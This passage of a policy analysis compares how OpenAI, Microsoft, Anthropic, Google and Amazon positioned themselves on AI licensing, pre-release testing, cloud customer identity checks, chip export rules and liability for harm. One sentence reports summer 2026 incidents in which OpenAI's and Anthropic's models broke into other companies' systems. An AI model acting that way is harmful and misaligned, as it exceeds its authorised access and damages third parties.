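The timing of OpenAI's reversal on licensing does not suggest that Microsoft, its main investor, was behind it, though the reversal does invite that suspicion. Microsoft had already invested billions of dollars in OpenAI when Altman asked for licences in 2023, and the two companies did not rewrite their deal until five months after the 2025 hearing. If Microsoft did want OpenAI to drop the idea, it left Altman to make the case publicly.

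Amazon welcomed the Action Plan when it came out in July 2025. The company's statement, in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), supports "consistent standards" for secure and responsible AI. Such standards could range from reporting requirements to permits.

### Federal review in 2026

The administration changed its mind about oversight after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, and the White House drafted an executive order on the subject.

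Trump postponed signing the order on 21 May. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) named Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks among the order's opponents, and listed OpenAI as a supporter. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) also gave Sacks and Zuckerberg a key role in the delay. Neither man spoke for a cloud partner of OpenAI or Anthropic.

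Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. It asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners; the draft had said up to 90 days. It also said it did not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

OpenAI and Microsoft both welcomed Trump's AI order. OpenAI's Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Microsoft's Smith called it "an important step". Clark (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight*, quotes both remarks but also claims that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed back because they feared voluntary reviews would become mandatory approval. The quotations in the article don't support this claim. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane did tell Politico he wanted the administration to hand the evaluations to CAISI, which already had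 "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with both labs. Lehane was asking to change who did the reviews, and OpenAI was happy to have its models reviewed.

Google's and Anthropic's actions are clearer than their opinions of the order. Both had submitted models to CAISI, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Google also said in July that it had given the government early access to a new cybersecurity model. Amazon is not on Mondaq's list, and no Amazon statement on the order is on record. Its Nova models have not been among the most capable, so the order may have mattered less to it.

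The reviews soon looked less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working towards general release as fast as it could. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps together amounted to licensing without a law. Conner's think tank frequently criticizes Trump, but the facts support much of his argument. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it could not easily refuse a request to wait.

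Smith also disliked the result. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said in an interview quoted in The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also said in the interview that the government lacked the tools it needed, and should avoid being heavy-handed but "have enough of a touch" to do what was necessary. He was asking for a law of some kind. By contrast, he said at a summit in India in February that AI companies know the right thing to do whatever the law, as Hersey reported in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (2026), but he was talking about matters such as child safety and jobs. He did not return to licences in either case.

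The White House finished its review framework by the August deadline and refused to publish it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia went to Washington on 4 August to go through the draft. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) adds Google. Neither article mentions Amazon, but neither gives a full list. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still secret on 13 October.

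Secrecy helps the companies that know the rules. They can plan their tests and launch dates around requirements that a start-up cannot read, which raises rivals' costs even without a licence fee. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Smith's complaint is more credible because Microsoft was among the few companies that stood to benefit from it.

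### OpenAI's test and Anthropic's veto

By then OpenAI was again asking for a mandatory rule, though not for a licence. On 2 June it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law that would require developers of the most capable models to put them through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not approve or block the models, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model before the evaluation was finished.

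The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the plan, points out that the rule is therefore only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment. If CAISI is too slow, the test may achieve nothing. The plan also relies on measurements that do not exist yet, including agreed ways to measure loss of control, and CAISI would develop these with the companies it was testing. OpenAI assumed that private assessors would do part of the work, but the commentary suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs.

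Anthropic answered eight days later with a tougher plan (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover any developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that makes any of these worse. It would also have to bring in an outside evaluator, who would see its unredacted risk report, use its best models and publish a review.

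The government could then act in any of four situations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the outside review found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay published the same day that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

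Anthropic's version of the plan could be much looser than the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft, which people have compared the plan to. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic would let a company that had met its duties release a model without waiting for a certificate. It also listed several optional limits on the agency's power. One would make the agency go to court for every penalty. Another would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, so it could use only the four grounds above.

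The proposals are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the government does nothing.

| Rule | Example | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Biden's 2023 order | The company can release the model, but must report its test results |
| Voluntary testing | Trump's June 2026 order | The company can release the model |
| Mandatory testing | OpenAI's 2026 plan | The company can release the model after the deadline |
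| Power to block | Anthropic's 2026 plan | The company can release the model if it has met its testing and reporting duties |
| Licence | Microsoft's 2023 scheme | The company cannot release the model |

This explains how OpenAI can support mandatory testing and oppose licences without contradicting itself. A test with a deadline puts a limit on delay.

Anthropic's plan would be awkward for its own investors. Google almost certainly meets the size thresholds as the developer of Gemini, so it too would have to publish risk reports and admit outside evaluators. Amazon and Microsoft would face the same rules if their own models passed the computing threshold. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer, so none of the three companies could evaluate Claude. But the plan puts testing and reporting duties on developers and does not revive Microsoft's idea of licensing data centres.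 Amazon and Google would probably be glad of that, but so would Anthropic, which needs new data centres quickly.

By September OpenAI was pressing harder for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed two California bills to set rules for independent AI assessors and auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it was now backing. Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities, a reason unrelated to Microsoft or Amazon. Public anger over the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems, may also have contributed.

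### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require frontier developers to report on their models and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties for companies that did not comply, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*. These duties do not amount to a licensing requirement. The draft would also override some state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The two representatives later turned their ideas on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) describes as building on the draft.

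None of the five companies has a recorded position for or against the draft. Both labs want outside assessment of frontier models, so they would presumably accept the audits. In September Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not name a bill. Anthropic said it could accept a federal law that overrides state rules only if that law was at least as strict as Anthropic's own plan. The draft gives CAISI's evaluators and private auditors different jobs from the ones Anthropic had in mind.

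### Who moved

The scores below separate prior approval, which includes licences and a power to block, from mandatory outside testing. A dash means no position is recorded. Late 2024 has no column because the labs' main step that year was their voluntary testing agreement.

| Company | Approval, mid-2023 | Approval, spring 2025 | Approval, late 2026 | Mandatory testing, mid-2023 | Mandatory testing, spring 2025 | Mandatory testing, late 2026 |
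|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +2 | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Microsoft | +2 | – | – | +2 | – | – |
| Anthropic | – | – | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Google | −1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of these scores are judgement calls. OpenAI gets −1 for testing in 2025 because it asked for a voluntary arrangement in place of a mandatory one. Anthropic gets +1 because it wanted the government to be good at testing but did not clearly ask for a duty on companies. On approval in late 2026, OpenAI gets −1 because its plan would not give CAISI a veto, though someone who gives more weight to Lehane's talk of slowing or stopping development might give it a 0.

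OpenAI changed its position the most. Within two years it dropped both of its 2023 requests, for licences and mandatory testing, and it later took up mandatory testing again but not licences. Microsoft supported licences as strongly as OpenAI in 2023 and then stopped talking about them, so the two companies' positions matched at first but cannot be compared after that. Microsoft endorsed OpenAI's 2023 idea within nine days. It has not publicly endorsed OpenAI's 2026 plan, perhaps because it now has its own models to consider or because it is waiting to see what Congress does.

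Anthropic supported mandatory testing in 2023 and again in 2026, when it also proposed letting the government block models. By then, Amazon and Google had invested tens of billions of dollars in the company. If either investor objected, the objection did not stop Anthropic from publishing the plan, which would also apply to Google. Because neither investor has commented, it is impossible to tell whether they moved closer to Anthropic's position or further from it.

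## Identity checks on cloud customers

Microsoft's 2023 plan for licensed data centres included a smaller proposal that cloud companies should know who is renting their computers, which does not depend on licences. Two presidents and the California legislature have tried to make some version of this law, and the cloud companies have mostly resisted.

### How a check works

If the law requires no checks, a cloud provider may ask very little of a company registered in Singapore that wants to rent 1,000 AI chips for three months. Providers told the US Commerce Department in 2021 that they had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls.

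Under a know-your-customer duty, a cloud provider must collect a company's name, address and payment details before opening an account and check them against a source that is harder to fake, such as an official company register. It must also look for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. This step matters a great deal for AI chips, because a company registered in Singapore could be a shell with a parent in Beijing. If the provider cannot confirm the details, it refuses the account or limits what the customer can do with it.

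Providers continue to check customers after sign-up. If a customer said it wanted to host a shopping site but then runs 1,000 AI chips at full load for six weeks, it is probably training a model. The provider may have to ask the customer about this, report it to the government and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, close the account. It also keeps records so that an investigator who traces a cyberattack to a rented server can find out who rented it.

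The cloud provider is responsible for checking customers' identities because it owns the machines, signs the contract, sends the bill and can cut off access. The 2024 US proposal would also have required it to determine whether a customer might be training a large model, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. OpenAI and Anthropic are US companies and mostly customers rather than providers, while the federal proposals have concerned foreign customers.

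Monitoring what cloud customers do is harder than checking who they are. A provider can count the chips a customer uses and the hours they run, but it usually can't see what they are computing. Several trade associations made this point in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter to the Commerce Department. They were right about the contents of a customer's work, but a provider is unlikely to miss a training run on thousands of its chips.

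### Microsoft's version

Smith called his 2023 scheme "KY3C", short for knowing the cloud, the customer and the content. Developers of the most powerful models would know their cloud by using only licensed data centres. Companies would know their customers when the use was sensitive. The public would know the content through labels on AI-generated video and audio.

Under Smith's plan, the company that dealt directly with a customer would have checked that customer's identity. Microsoft would have checked a bank that used GPT-4 through Azure, while OpenAI would have checked a bank that bought access from OpenAI. The plan would therefore have given some of the work to the labs, although Smith admitted that somebody still had to decide who would collect and keep which data.

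He also suggested that data-centre operators could help to enforce export controls. Even with the reports on large training runs, he was offering to have Microsoft check only a fairly small number of customers with large or sensitive projects, not everyone who rents a server.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

President Trump signed the first order on identity checks for cloud customers on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It was aimed at hackers, who could rent an American server, attack someone from it and move to another before investigators caught up. Trump directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented servers and storage rather than finished software, to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

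President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added two duties. Providers would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. They would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked their customers' identities.

BIS combined the two orders in a proposal on 29 January 2024. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, named Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Google Cloud among the companies the proposal would bind. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, said in its comment that these companies' identity programmes would cover a foreign customer's beneficial owners as well as the customer. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists further duties, including keeping the records for two years and certifying the programme every year.

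The Commerce Department could also ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a country where many people misused American servers. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The proposal did not set a fixed size for the AI models that providers would have to report. BIS would decide the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed.

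Much of the opposition was due to the rule's breadth. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for information, so a rule about foreigners would have affected Americans too. It would have covered someone renting one cheap server as well as someone training a frontier model.

### What the companies told the government

The department's first request for ideas, in September 2021, drew 21 comments. The 2024 proposal drew 522, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters asked the department to drop the disclosure requirements, and others wanted it to cover fewer products and providers.

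Amazon's cloud business argued that the rule would work against its own national-security aims. Amazon said customers might move to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own, and that it would have to divert resources from better ways of stopping abuse, as Friedman reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). The argument about foreign clouds is convincing for ordinary servers, which customers can rent almost anywhere, but weaker for a customer who needs 10,000 of the newest AI chips, which far fewer companies can supply.

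Microsoft's response was milder. It asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and minimize the collection of customer data (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*), so it still accepted checks in principle. This is consistent with Smith's proposal the year before for customer checks covering sensitive uses and large training runs, though Microsoft might have been expected to sound more enthusiastic after making that proposal.

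The trade associations supplied most of the detailed objections:

- The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), whose members include Amazon and Google, doubted that the identity checks would work. It also thought the department might be exceeding the powers Congress had given it, and found fault with the exemption process.
- BSA, a software group to which Microsoft belongs, wanted BIS to handle hacking and AI in separate rules. It asked for reports on AI training only above a set size, such as 10²⁶ operations, and for exemptions for lower-risk governments.
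- The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), saw a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which limits when a provider may hand over customers' data. It also objected to a 30-day deadline for cutting off resellers that broke the rules.
- The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, or i2Coalition, which speaks for web hosts and data centres, criticised the cost estimates and said there was no evidence that the checks would be effective.

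In their joint letter, the associations asked BIS to limit the AI reports to customers from countries of concern. BSA also wanted the rule to exclude platform and software services, where the customer uses a finished tool on someone else's machines. That exclusion could have benefited both the labs and their partners, since ChatGPT, Bedrock and Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models are much closer to finished tools than to bare servers.

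The industry was partly trying to avoid costs, but CSET, an independent research centre at Georgetown University, shared some of its doubts. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET advised BIS to go ahead with only the identity checks for now and to explain more clearly what the AI reports were for. That supports the companies' complaint about the AI reports, but not the claim that identity checks are pointless.

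In 2021, Microsoft and Google Cloud both defended the security of their platforms and warned that regulation could cause damage, according to Friedman (2021), *Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse*. Google's view of the 2024 version of the proposal is not on record, and CCIA's comment is weak evidence of it because Google is only one of CCIA's members. No position on the proposal from OpenAI or Anthropic has come to light either, but the docket has 522 comments, so they may have commented.

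BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to require the AI reports, but his own 2021 order on foreign customers remained in effect. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the text as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Six months later, *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, described the cloud market as "unregulated" and discussed customer checks as one possible reform.

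### California's version

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, also included a customer check. It applied to operators of computing clusters with a peak capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at the 16-bit precision common in training.

The bill required operators to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a model it covered, and to find out the customer's business purpose and whether they meant to train such a model. Operators also had to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill treated American and foreign customers alike.

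In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and offered to support the bill if he made changes. One was to delete this duty, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with the safety of developers. The first reason was weak because the federal rule was still a proposal.

This request is the best candidate for a lab lobbying on behalf of its cloud partners. Amazon and Google would have had to do the checking, and proving its identity would have cost Anthropic almost nothing. But Anthropic also had its own interest, since the bill would have required its suppliers to be able to shut down the computers it used. It was also trying to narrow the bill in several other ways, and the request was one line in a long letter. The duty stayed in the bill, and in August Anthropic still told the governor that the bill's benefits probably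 outweighed its costs. Even if Amazon or Google cared strongly about the request, Anthropic did not push very hard for it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so the duty never became law.

### The November 2026 rule

The older proposals would have required cloud providers to identify their customers, but not necessarily to refuse them. By 2026 the main worry in Washington was that Chinese companies could rent the chips that export controls stopped them from buying. BIS itself had concluded in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

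The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control this kind of access directly. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by a data-centre contractor. In the same month, BIS made customer checks and safeguards on remote access a condition for considering certain chip sales to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

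BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) under existing export law, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

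"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites.

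The limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. Running 760 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ that BSA suggested in 2024 as a reporting threshold.

Under this rule, the Singapore company with the parent in Beijing is over the limit if its 1,000 chips are H100s. An overseas data centre that already had the chips would need a licence before it started serving the company, because the rule also covers changes in the use of exported chips. A data centre that was already supplying such a customer has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS decides case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for an online shop.

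The rule works as a know-your-customer duty because companies cannot comply without checking who their customers are. BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. But the licence requirement applies to exported chips, so a Chinese company that rents machines inside the United States seems to fall outside the rule. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

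The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into force without first publishing a proposal, so the companies had no formal chance to object before it took effect. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

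None of the five companies has a recorded position on the rule yet, and the recorded reactions come mostly from lawyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". The complaint is fair because BIS had told the industry for years that renting out computing power was not an export. The firm also suggested that operators might comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

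Smaller operators may have more to lose than Microsoft or Amazon. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) predicted much closer scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described one such company, Megaspeed International of Singapore, which is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. An operator built around a few Chinese tenants could lose most of its business, while a hyperscaler has other customers and a large compliance department. Still, the hyperscalers would lose any large Chinese customers they have abroad.

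### Checks on people who use the models

Someone who rents chips can train a model, while someone who uses Claude or GPT online gets only answers, to questions the lab can see. The lab can therefore see misuse much more clearly than a cloud company can see what happens in a training run. But a lab also has millions of users, many of whom have given it little more than an email address.

The labs have written their own rules about Chinese customers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China. Microsoft said its own service had not changed, so eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI was therefore stricter than Microsoft about who could use the same models, while depending on Microsoft for nearly all its computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI also began requiring organisations to provide a government identity document to use some of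 its most advanced models through the API.

In September 2025, Anthropic went further by refusing service to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not sell Claude, such as China. A Chinese company could no longer buy Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

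These limits are only as effective as the identity checks behind them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were doing this for distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Some of the traffic had come through cloud platforms that resell Claude, and Anthropic called for a joint response from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a House committee earlier that month.

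Distillation gives the labs a reason to want stricter identity checks than they needed in 2023. When Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, Amazon has the customer's account details, so Anthropic may need Amazon's help to find out who the customer is. The partner then does more of the work on checks that mostly benefit the lab. Google is an exception because it also has Gemini to protect.

### Scores for checks on cloud customers

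The scores below cover only identity checks on cloud customers. Microsoft gets +2 for proposing such checks in 2023 and −1 for asking for large changes to the 2024 proposal, which covered many more customers than Microsoft's own plan. Amazon also gets −1, though its criticism was harsher. Anthropic gets −2 for asking California to delete the requirement from a state bill. Amazon was responding to a federal proposal, so the gap between its score and Anthropic's means little.

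| Company | Mid-2023 | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | +2 | −1 | – | – |
| Anthropic | – | −2 | – | – |
| Amazon | – | −1 | – | – |
| Google | – | – | – | – |

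## Liability for harm and the state AI safety bills

SB 1047 dealt mostly with the companies that train the largest models and their liability if a model helped cause a catastrophe. Customer identity checks were a minor part of the bill. State legislators have argued about liability ever since, and it has divided Anthropic from Google more openly than the identity checks did.

### Who pays when a chatbot does harm

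Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on Claude, which the shop buys through Amazon's Bedrock. A customer asks how to remove a stain, and the chatbot tells him to mix two products that react to form a poisonous gas. Anthropic developed the model, Amazon hosted it, the shop deployed it and the customer used it, so a court could blame any of the four.

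If no AI-specific law applies, the court would usually ask who failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the injury. Anthropic may have tested Claude badly, the shop may have removed a safety warning, and the customer may have ignored a label. Amazon has the best defence, because it neither trained the model nor chose this use for it. But a court will not necessarily dismiss the claims against the cloud company early. After a Florida teenager killed himself, his mother sued Google as well as Character.AI, which made the chatbot he had been using. In May 2025 a federal judge let several claims against Google go ahead, including a claim that it had supplied a component of the product. That December, the heirs of a woman killed by her son sued Microsoft along with OpenAI.

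How much the customer collects also depends on which defendants can pay. Suppose the customer wins $10 million and the court puts 60% of the blame on the shop and 40% on Anthropic, but the shop is bankrupt. Under several liability, Anthropic pays only its own $4 million and the customer doesn't recover the rest. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $10 million from Anthropic. Lawyers therefore look for the richest defendant they can plausibly blame, which is often the cloud company.

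Companies can agree among themselves who pays through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's damages and legal costs. In late 2023 all five companies promised to protect business customers against some copyright claims over what their AI products generated. Anthropic's promise covered customers who bought Claude through Bedrock, so Anthropic took on that risk even when Amazon made the sale. A copyright indemnity would not help the shop with a poisoned customer, so the shop would have to negotiate broader protection. Even with a broad indemnity, the customer could still sue the shop, and the shop could recover its costs from Anthropic only if Anthropic could pay.

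### What a cloud company should want

Amazon cannot test every model on Bedrock as thoroughly as the model's developer can, and its fee on each sale would be tiny compared with the damages from a disaster. So as a host, it should want the law to hold the developer or the business that deployed the model liable, even though it owns shares in Anthropic.

That reason doesn't apply when the cloud company hosts its own model. Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so it pays the same total however a law divides damages between developer and host. It gains only if the law shifts damages to the businesses and people who use the model. Meyer reported that Google opposed making developers responsible for misuse in its 2025 AI Action Plan proposal.

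In 2023 Microsoft mainly hosted other companies' models, but it already had a reason to protect developers from liability because it shared in OpenAI's losses. It gained a second reason when it began training its own MAI models.

### What SB 1047 would have cost

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. A developer could be responsible if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, even when a criminal used the model to cause it.

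Senator Wiener softened the bill several times. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the March version, and Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the last big round of changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The main differences in liability were these:

| Term | Earlier versions | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a critical harm | Reasonable care |
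| When the state could seek civil penalties | Even if the violation had harmed nobody | Only after harm, theft or an imminent risk to the public |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, not counting labour, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the market price of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| False certifications | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Joint and several liability | All defendants | Only affiliated companies that had structured themselves to avoid liability |

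"Reasonable assurance" comes close to a promise about the result, while reasonable care concerns conduct, so a developer that had acted sensibly could defend itself even after a disaster. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), no single factor would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

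The bill's penalties were lighter for cloud companies than for developers. The developer of a model that took $100 million of computing to train faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. A cloud company that broke the customer-check rules faced up to $50,000, with a ceiling of $10 million for a series of related violations. The attorney general could also sue for damages, but the bill did not make Amazon responsible for Claude merely because Claude ran on Amazon's machines.

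The bill also voided any contract clause that shifted a developer's liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Anthropic could not have made the shop cover the state's claims as a condition of using Claude. But this provision does not seem to stop Anthropic from promising to cover Amazon's liability. Considered only as a host, Amazon therefore had little reason to oppose the liability terms.

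### The letters of summer 2024

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) described tech giants as vocal opponents of the bill and reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta had all sent legislators long letters. The article appeared on 12 August, three days before the amendments, so those letters were about a harsher version. There is no sign that Microsoft or Google came to support the softer one.

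Amazon has no recorded position of its own. But CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, opposed the amended bill in a coalition alert dated 23 August, telling legislators that the bill's effects would go "far beyond 'Big Tech'" and reach independent labs and academics (CCIA, 2024). Chamber of Progress, another trade group with ties to both companies, had complained in the spring that developers would have to prevent harm by "subsequent third parties who make use of the model".

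This is a developer's complaint. A company that only rented out computers would have been happy to see developers pay for harm. Amazon also builds models and sells those of smaller developers, which may be why it was content to let such groups speak. Their letters are still weak evidence of Amazon's view.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. It argued that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters best left to federal agencies with the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also repeated a congresswoman's warning that companies might leave California. It said states could still regulate issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI did not discuss the bill's penalties or standard of care in the letter, or say who should pay for a catastrophe.

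Microsoft had written at least nine days earlier. This is weak evidence that OpenAI followed its investor, because Meta, which had no stake in OpenAI, had also written by then. The bill would have placed some burden on every large developer, and most of them opposed it.

Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed a far weaker bill. The claim that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 is roughly true of July 2024 but omits the company's position in August.

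In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but would support it if legislators made all of the changes it listed. The main change would replace most enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards. A developer would write and publish its own safety plan. Before any harm occurred, the state would punish the developer only for failing to publish or follow the plan, lying about it, or creating an imminent danger. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe that someone else had initiated, the developer would still share the liability.

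Anthropic compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. A court would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the attack. But developers can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Someone who explained Anthropic's positions by its financial interests would not have predicted this argument, since it makes Anthropic responsible for some of what its customers do.

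The trade Anthropic was offering had advantages for it, though. Enforcement before harm costs money every year, while a catastrophe may never happen. Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose only the $20 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Google could have paid far more than Anthropic in 2024, so the same law was a bigger threat to Google.

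In the letter, Anthropic also asked the legislature to remove a uniform pricing rule, which would have required cloud companies and developers to publish price schedules and apply them to everyone, with exceptions for public bodies and academic research. The rule could have disrupted the special computing deals between the labs and their partners. Anthropic argued that it was unrelated to catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. This request served Amazon and Google at least as well as the one about customer checks, but it also served Anthropic. Calvin says that both start-ups and larger companies had complained about the rule, which the legislature dropped.

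On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It counted the liability terms among the benefits because they tied what a company might owe to the quality of its safety plan. Anthropic still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous.

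OpenAI and Anthropic sent these letters on the same day but disagreed about whether to wait for Congress. Anthropic also thought national security might be better handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Two years later, Congress was still debating drafts.

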